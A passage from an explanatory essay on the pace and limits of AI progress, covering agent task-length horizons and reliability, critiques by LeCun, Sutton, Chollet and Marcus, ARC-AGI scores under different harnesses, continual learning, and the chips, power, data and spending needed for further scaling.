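| Implied 50% horizon | about 54 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates, made by drawing METR's curve through the two success rates and assuming the tasks take 3 and 6 hours. By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon hardly changed.

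In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam bases his criticism on the higher standard of 80% success. He calculates that, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI meets this standard only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says the horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index and METR's data are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and argues that the gap is widening.

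Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while Naam notes that an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time. Dividing 16 hours by ten gives about an hour and a half, which is no longer than the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's tasks. A factor of ten doesn't close the gap at 80%. Agents seem to fail even short tasks fairly often for reasons unrelated to length, perhaps because the researcher didn't mention something that a colleague would have known. Naam's case is therefore strong on reliability but weaker on the pace of progress, since success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could bias the trend in either direction.

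Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

Judgement is harder to test. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's employees scored them. Newsroom America reports that the employees found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.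 A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, but both studies fit the pattern of models improving faster at carrying out plans than at choosing good ones.

### More code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. At the upper end, there was 2.8 times as much activity for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

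This could be because programmers are writing more code than a feature needs, or starting projects that nobody wants. Review and testing may also take as long as they used to, as happened with Bun. Downloads depend on how many people need a program, so they could stay flat even if the software got better.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI but thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools, from early 2025, are long out of date. When METR tried again with newer ones, many developers didn't want to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but couldn't reliably estimate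 by how much.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for the gap between AI systems' test scores and their practical effects. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They separate four steps that people tend to merge: researchers invent a better model, companies build products on it, people learn to use those products, and organisations change how they work. Each step has its own pace, and inventing models faster doesn't make organisations change faster. Factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Replacing a big steam engine with a big electric motor helped little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building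 around the flow of work and retrained their staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that exam results measure usefulness. A model that passes the bar exam has shown knowledge of law, but a lawyer's daily work is different and harder to test. They expect adoption to be even slower in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

ChatGPT spread faster than almost any earlier product, but many people who tried generative AI used it little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used it, but so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is too old to describe current use, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

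The electricity comparison is easier to dispute. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories they powered, but a capable enough agent could read a company's documents, learn its procedures and do much of its own installation. A business might then add AI workers roughly as it hires people, without rebuilding everything first. This depends on the reliability Naam finds missing, because if an agent fails one short task in five, someone has to check all of them.

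The two camps also trust different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who, like him, regard AI as normal technology prefer to look at markets. A critic had cited METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index against him, and Hanania replied with an article by Naam. But stock prices and capability curves measure different things, so investors who expect slow adoption could be right even if METR's chart is accurate.

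In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides expected models to master most existing benchmarks soon but thought they might still fail at mundane tasks. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system much stronger and more general than those of the time, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

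## What present networks may lack

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers, most of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The wording leaves unclear whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems counts as scaling up or as a new approach, and someone could answer "very unlikely" while expecting AGI soon by another route. The researchers also answered before OpenAI released o3 or GPT-5, so the figure is a poor guide to what they think now.

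Critics mostly say that the current method can't produce a machine that understands the physical world, keeps learning while in use, or picks up a new task from a few examples.

### What a four-year-old has seen

In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code and win medals in mathematics but can't clear a dinner table. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, which researchers call Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

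LeCun thinks language models have had the wrong kind of experience. He compares the text they train on with what a child has seen by the age of four, as he had also done two years earlier in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024):

| | 2024 lecture | 2026 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes |
| Text in total | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
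| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Fibres in the optic nerves | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Seen by the child | 1,100 terabytes | 110 terabytes |

The multiplication is right. For 2026, 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte comes to 115 trillion bytes, which LeCun rounds down. But the child's lead has shrunk from a factor of 55 to 1.2, mostly because he now assumes that each nerve fibre carries a tenth as much. The comparison can't prove much because it depends so heavily on that one uncertain number.

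The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives nearly the same signal the whole time, while a page of text repeats itself much less. LeCun has answered that repetition is useful, because a learner can only learn to predict what is predictable.

Blind children are a harder case, since they learn to reason without any of those 110 terabytes. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that LeCun points to touch instead. Thorbecke notes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that people still cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that language is the best path to intelligence. Her case is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require the terabytes, but weaker evidence for learning from text alone, because she could act on things with her hands and feel the result.

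LeCun thinks the problem lies in how networks learn from visual data. More data would be easy to get, since he estimates that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour.

### Predicting the cars and ignoring the leaves

Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces left or right equally often. In the next frame of the video, a certain pixel on the left is equally likely to be bright (1) or dark (0). A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for predicting either 1 or 0. It therefore predicts a frame with two half-bright balls, which never occurs. A language model avoids this problem by giving a separate probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video model can't do the same for every possible frame because there are too many to list.

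Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible continuation at random. LeCun still objects that such a network has to generate every detail, including those that don't matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate what other cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be.

He proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present clip into a vector $s_x$, and another turns the following clip into a vector $s_y$. A third network, the predictor, estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$ and, in a robot, from the action $a$ that the robot is about to take. Training reduces

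$$\text{error} = \lVert \text{Pred}(s_x, a) - s_y \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the encoders too, so they can learn to omit the leaves. They could also produce the same vector for every clip, which would make the error zero but the vectors useless. To prevent this, developers either make the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first or add a penalty when the vectors carry too little information.

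A robot can then plan by trying sequences of actions inside the predictor and choosing one whose predicted outcome is close to its goal. LeCun wants to stack several such models. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport and catch a plane, and lower levels would plan how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, a network Meta published in 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the paper's summary. Meta trained the network on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It identified the motion in short clips 77.3% of the time. Its five best guesses about what a person in a kitchen would do next included the right action 39.7% of the time. After training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it controlled robot arms in laboratories it had not seen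 before. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65 to 80% of its attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it down elsewhere. LeCun also cites a study in which an earlier version distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those with vanishing objects, while pixel predictors and language models of the time performed close to chance.

These results show that the idea works on a small scale. But a robot that fails once in every three or four attempts to move an object can't clear a table either, and the network had seen far more than a child has. Meta attached V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about video, which suggests that the two methods can work together.

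Language models have also learned to control robots. In 2023 Google built RT-2 by taking a network trained on text and images from the web and training it further on robot recordings, with arm movements written as tokens. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for a predecessor without the web training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, though the robot made many mistakes. Its network, π0.5, also started from a model of text and images, and its training included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots.

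LeCun argued in a 2026 lecture that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on data such as video. That is hard to reconcile with the robot results, where training on web text and pictures clearly helped with physical tasks. His point about speed of learning is much stronger. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they needed vastly more than 20 hours of practice and still can't drive everywhere.

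LeCun has a stake in the answer because he now runs AMI Labs, a company built on the alternative to language models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes the company as a billion-dollar bet. He also advises young researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models.

### Why the parameters stay fixed after training

A language model's parameters do not change as people use it, whereas an employee who makes a mistake one day can usually avoid it the next. Some of the reasons are practical. Millions of people share one set of parameters, so changing them in response to one user would affect everyone. Developers also want to test a version before they release it and then keep it as it is.

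Training a network on something new can also make it lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights equal to 1 has correctly learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It is then trained only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second number in this input is 0, training changes only $w_1$, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right but gives 4 for the old one. It could fit both examples with weights of 3 and −1, and alternating between the examples during training would find those weights.

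Developers can limit how much a network forgets when it is trained on new data by mixing in old training data. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't suit an assistant that is supposed to learn from one correction by one user.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton thinks this is a fundamental flaw. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. If a user responds in a way the model did not predict, the network does not change. He also said that a language model has no goal, so nothing in its world makes one answer right and another wrong. It therefore can't learn from ordinary life, because learning requires a way to discover mistakes.

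Patel replied that language models had already won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad after training that rewarded correct answers, so they did have a goal in mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics only requires working out the consequences of known rules, while learning about the real world requires acting in it. This answer doesn't fully cover programming agents. During training, they run code whose behaviour they can't always predict, see what happens and get a reward if the tests pass. Sutton's complaint about goals is accurate for pretraining but not for later training. He is right, though, that the learning stops once training ends.

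He also expects trouble for a more general reason, which he calls the big world hypothesis: the world is far too large for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand. A new employee becomes useful by learning what a particular client likes and how the company works, and none of that is on the internet.

A few months before the interview, Silver and Sutton (2025) had proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, with rewards based on measurements from the world. (David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo.) An agent that helps with fitness, for example, could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats it can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained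 only to match human judgement can't find anything its judges fail to appreciate. A system trained on the ideas of a thousand years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and people got beyond those ideas by running experiments.

This essay is more favourable to the current method than Sutton was in the interview. It says that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Its main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work and then generated a hundred million more by practising against a proof checker. This is close to Patel's suggestion to start with human knowledge and continue with experience. Sutton told him that this was possible in principle, but that researchers who started with human knowledge had always become attached to it and lost to those who started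 without it.

### Can notes replace learning?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel a more practical list in October 2025. As Willison quotes him, agents couldn't yet do an employee's work because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't use a computer properly and couldn't learn continually: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He thought fixing all this would take about a decade. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that missing context and a few specific weaknesses, especially in using computers, were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that much of this looked like it could be fixed quickly.

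A year later, agents such as OpenAI's dots operate their own computers and work through long tasks, so part of the list is out of date. Of the items on it, continual learning has changed least, unless keeping notes counts as a form of it.

The argument for notes is that an assistant doesn't need new weights if it can reread what it has learned. The agents that rewrote Bun worked this way, since each new copy of Claude started from a written guide and a table of earlier findings. But a context window has limited space. If an assistant took in the 20,000 words a day that an employee might read and hear at work, that would be about 27,000 tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, and a window of a million tokens would be full after 37 working days. The assistant would then have to rely on summaries and searches.

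Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, gives an example in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). People who lose their sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. Reading instructions wouldn't have been enough. This matters less for office work, because most of what a new colleague has to know can be put into words, even if nobody has written it down yet.

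Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build networks that keep learning. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. Each weight would have its own step size, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The network would also keep adding units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety the network started with. Sutton and his colleagues published the second idea in *Nature* in 2024 under the name continual backpropagation. Javed doesn't think these methods can just be switched on in an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. They hope to have a much better system within a couple of years. Nobody has shown that the method works in a network the size of ChatGPT's. Sutton and Javed were talking to investors when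 they made these claims.

A cruder kind of continual learning is already in use. Cursor, a program for writing code, collects many users' reactions to its suggestions and retrains its suggestion model on the whole batch. In 2025 its developer reported that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Javed accepts that this is continual learning but calls it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with thousands of others. Researchers at MIT found in 2025 that, for the same gain on a new task, reinforcement learning erases fewer old skills than training on example answers, apparently because it changes the model's answers less. Frequent updates to ordinary language models therefore look more feasible than Sutton suggests.

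### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because one can buy skill with practice. A chess program with a billion practice games may beat a child who has played ten and still be the slower learner. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some refinements, for tasks that a system learns to a given standard, it is the average of

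$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising to the task}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

To test this he designed puzzles that need almost no knowledge. As *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle in this format, easier than most real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

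```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0 3 0    0 0 0      4 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 5
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0      0 0 1 -> 0 0 0      6 0 0 -> ?
2 0 0    2 3 0      0 0 0    4 0 1      0 0 8
```

The rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the test grid, the 6 drops to the bottom row and the 5 lands on top of the 8. Neither example has two cells in one column, so the solver must already know that solid things stack. A grid of nine cells with ten possible values each allows a billion answers, so guessing is hopeless.

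ARC-AGI-2, the second version, combines several rules in one puzzle or makes a rule depend on context. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that 407 volunteers made 13,405 attempts at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and usually took between 1.5 and 20 minutes to solve one. Leading models scored 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%. That score is believable because Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 90% two months earlier.

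Each ARC puzzle is probably resistant to memorisation, as people had claimed, but developers can generate millions of similar ones for models to practise on. In 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, noticed that one of Google's models used the usual ARC code matching digits to colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it, so its training had probably included ARC puzzles. Chollet's formula divides by such practice, so a model that has had more of it rates lower for the same score.

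### Games without instructions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the first two versions of the ARC Prize test covered only static reasoning, while the third requires exploring, planning, remembering and working out the goal. In the third version, the player gets a small game with no instructions and has to learn from what happens after each move.

The scoring rewards learning from few moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level is the square of the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the number the AI needed:

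$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 actions to solve a level and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. An agent can therefore score very low either because it can't solve the levels or because it takes far more actions than a person to solve them.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, even the best models scored below 1%. Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

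| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries only its own notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. OpenAI, which had a reason to point out the difference, reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these features let Sol solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

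Astra's parameters are the same under both harnesses, so the 37-point gap measures how much its score drops when it has to rely on its own notes. Human players kept their memory between moves, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people in that respect. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and uses it to compare companies on equal terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which used different harnesses. With the same harness, the score still rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

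The result supports both sides of the debate about learning on the job. Astra learned unfamiliar games almost perfectly without any change to its weights, as the defenders of context and notes would expect. But its own written notes were a poor substitute for its full memory, even though the games were far shorter than a job.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Astra kept notes on positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to search for solutions to a maze and to track moving guards.

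Whether Astra is intelligent by the 2019 definition depends on what counts as experience. It needs less experience than a person within a game, but enormously more if the trillions of tokens and many practice tasks it trained on beforehand are included. ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience within the game, so a good score on it doesn't rebut the objection that these networks need a huge amount of training before they can learn efficiently.

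In 2024 Chollet called language models an off-ramp on the way to AGI, and critics still quote him, but his view has since changed. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in spring 2026 he said a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. That rise came within six months. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, then described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation in a statement he reviewed. It didn't call Astra AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

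### How well the critics have predicted

The psychologist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. He wrote that the field might already be reaching the limits of scale, and that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended systems that combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit rules and formulas like those in algebra and computer programs.

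The prediction about reasoning failed quickly. GPT-4 reasoned far better a year later, and today's models solve problems that no one could solve in 2022. His warning about truthfulness has held up better, since models still state falsehoods with confidence. He was also right that larger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough, and agents now rely heavily on running code and checking proofs with symbolic software.

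Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall didn't name a measure or a date, so no result can settle whether he was right. Enthusiasts have done no better when they gave dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays. He has a point, because many of his opponents thought explicit symbols were unnecessary. But he had long urged engineers to design the symbolic machinery, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra learned to write its symbolic shorthand through training. Sutton's old argument for general methods over human design explains this at least as well as Marcus's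 position does. Marcus also doubts that the skill will prove robust on open-ended tasks, and neither the ARC scores nor anything OpenAI has published settles whether it will.

LeCun's lectures show a similar pattern. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things language models were not good for. By 2026 he found it puzzling that they succeeded in mathematics but failed at kitchen tasks. The later lecture leaves out his argument about multiplying errors, a flaw he had called impossible to fix without a major redesign, but his conclusion is the same. His claims about robots and learning speed have held up much better than those about what text predictors would never do on a screen.

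Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing. That was a fair description of pretraining at the time, but progress sped up again in 2026. Sutton's larger forecast is that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. It has no date and is still open. Karpathy's ten-year forecast has nine years left.

The critics' most testable prediction is a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, learning almost any new video game within hours, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In September 2026 Marcus wrote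 that, to his knowledge, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The video game and proof tasks look closest to being achieved. Whether a book is of Pulitzer calibre will depend on the judges.

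## How far chips, power, data and money can carry further growth

The critics in the previous section doubt the method. A developer who trusts it still needs more chips, electricity, text and money for every tenfold increase in computation. The amounts have grown like this:

| Model | Released | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
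| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

OpenAI published the first figure, and Epoch AI estimated the other two from public clues. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, computation grew about 1,600-fold in five years, or slightly more than fourfold a year. Across a wider set of leading models, Epoch AI finds that it grew about fivefold a year.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra or the other closed models of 2026. The closest is Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The strongest models are therefore not always the largest, and outsiders can't tell whether the trend has continued since mid-2025.

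### Two or three more tenfold increases

Five more years of fivefold growth would multiply Grok 4's computation by 3,125, giving about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030. In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether anyone could carry out a run of that size. Its report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by then:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (central estimate) |
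|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delays inside and between chips | 10³¹ FLOP |

The tightest constraint sets the ceiling at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the computation used to train Grok 4. That leaves room for about 2.6 more tenfold increases, and fivefold yearly growth would reach the ceiling in spring 2029. By the 2022 scaling formula, that much extra computation would remove about 60% of the loss that remains above the floor. The estimates are uncertain, however, and the range for power ran from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which would allow between 1.6 and 3.6 tenfold increases.

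Epoch AI doesn't seem to have replaced this ceiling. In a 2025 report, it and EPRI, the research institute of the American power industry, expected the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, which is compatible with the older figure.

### Chips and memory

The computation in a run is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. With 100,000 of them working at 40% of full speed for 100 days:

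$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26}$$

This is somewhat less than Grok 4 took. A training run at the ceiling would need 58 million H100s for the same 100 days. If each chip were five times as fast and the run lasted 300 days, about 4 million would be enough.

Chip supply is growing quickly, but probably not fivefold a year. Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's revenue was $96 billion in the quarter to July 2026, roughly twice as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI has estimated that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, so twice the spending buys about 2.6 times as much new computation as a year earlier.

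A single training run's computation can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if a company gives the run a larger share of its chips or lets it last longer. There is some room to shift chips, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and unreleased work, and much less for the final training of the models it released. But a run can't use more chips than the company has, and one that lasts two years would finish with outdated methods.

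Memory is a separate bottleneck. A chip must read a model's weights over and over, so AI processors use stacks of very fast memory, which only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make in large amounts. Micron says this memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as the ordinary kind. In December 2025 it announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply data centres. A new memory factory takes years to build, so supply can't rise quickly even when prices are high.

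### Power and data centres

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew about 27 megawatts. A run at the ceiling would need about 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed for such a run by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

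The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026. It would take more than six data centres of that size to reach 6 gigawatts. The United States uses about 480 gigawatts of electricity on average, so 6 gigawatts is only slightly more than 1% of that. Delivering that much power to one place within a few years is the hard part, because power lines, grid connections and gas turbines all have long waiting lists.

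Developers can pay to get around some of this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs 50 to 60 billion dollars. Electricity to run it for a year costs about $0.6 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses at least $10 billion in value each year, so a company would rather pay three times the usual price for power than leave the chips idle. At its first large site in Memphis, xAI brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

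A company can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. The sites need fast connections to constantly exchange their updates to the weights, but no single site has to supply all 6 gigawatts. Power is therefore more likely to delay the next tenfold increases than to prevent them.

### When human-written text runs out

Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, the rule $C \approx 6ND$ becomes

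$$C \approx 0.3\,D^2$$

so a hundredfold increase in computation needs ten times as much text. Grok 4's budget would call for about 41 trillion tokens, and a run at the ceiling for about 820 trillion.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor material and allows for developers using good text several times. They expected developers to have used the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they keep training small networks on far more text than the formula recommends. By the rule above, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well below the limit set by power. Epoch AI's estimate for data in the table is higher because it also counts images, video and other sources.

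In a 2022 version of the paper, the researchers predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026. They predicted a later date after others showed that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and articles, and that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once. In experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, training on the same text up to four times worked nearly as well as training on new text. Further passes helped less and less, and after about 40 they no longer helped.

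The stock of text available for training can also shrink. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, found in 2024 that publishers had barred AI crawlers from about 28% of the text from the most important sources in a widely used web collection, most of it within a year.

### Training on text that models write

Developers also have models write training text, known as synthetic data, but errors may build up when models learn from other models' output. Suppose a rare word makes up one token in 1,000 on average, and a model writes a training text of 1,000 tokens. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, a model trained only on that text won't learn the word, and neither will later models trained only on its output. Over many generations, the text loses its unusual parts first.

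Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models can get worse when each is trained on text written by the one before. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the decline was slight.

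Few developers would throw away their original data, so the more relevant experiment keeps it and adds to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two procedures in a simple statistical model. If each round replaces the data, the error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times as large as at the start. If each round adds to it, the error grows by

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

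which never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. Small language models behaved similarly. So collapse is a real effect of a procedure that a sensible developer can avoid.

A model can avoid collapse without learning anything new from synthetic data. One modest use of such data is to rewrite good text so that a model learns more of the facts already in it. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this by training versions of its Kimi K2 model on encyclopedic text. A version trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8% on a test of factual recall, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites scored 28.9%.

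Anything beyond that requires information from outside the model, for example from a proof checker or a test suite. The data limit is therefore much looser for mathematics and programming than for subjects where answers are hard to check.

### Who pays

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. Much of it goes to data centres. Four more years of growth at that rate would take yearly spending to about $7 trillion, nearly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. Spending can't keep growing this fast until 2030 unless AI makes the economy much larger first. A single 6-gigawatt site would cost at least $300 billion at Huang's price, though its owner could use it to serve customers after the training run.

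The spending makes sense only if customers eventually pay for it. Anthropic had to open its books before it sold shares to the public in November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives these figures:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
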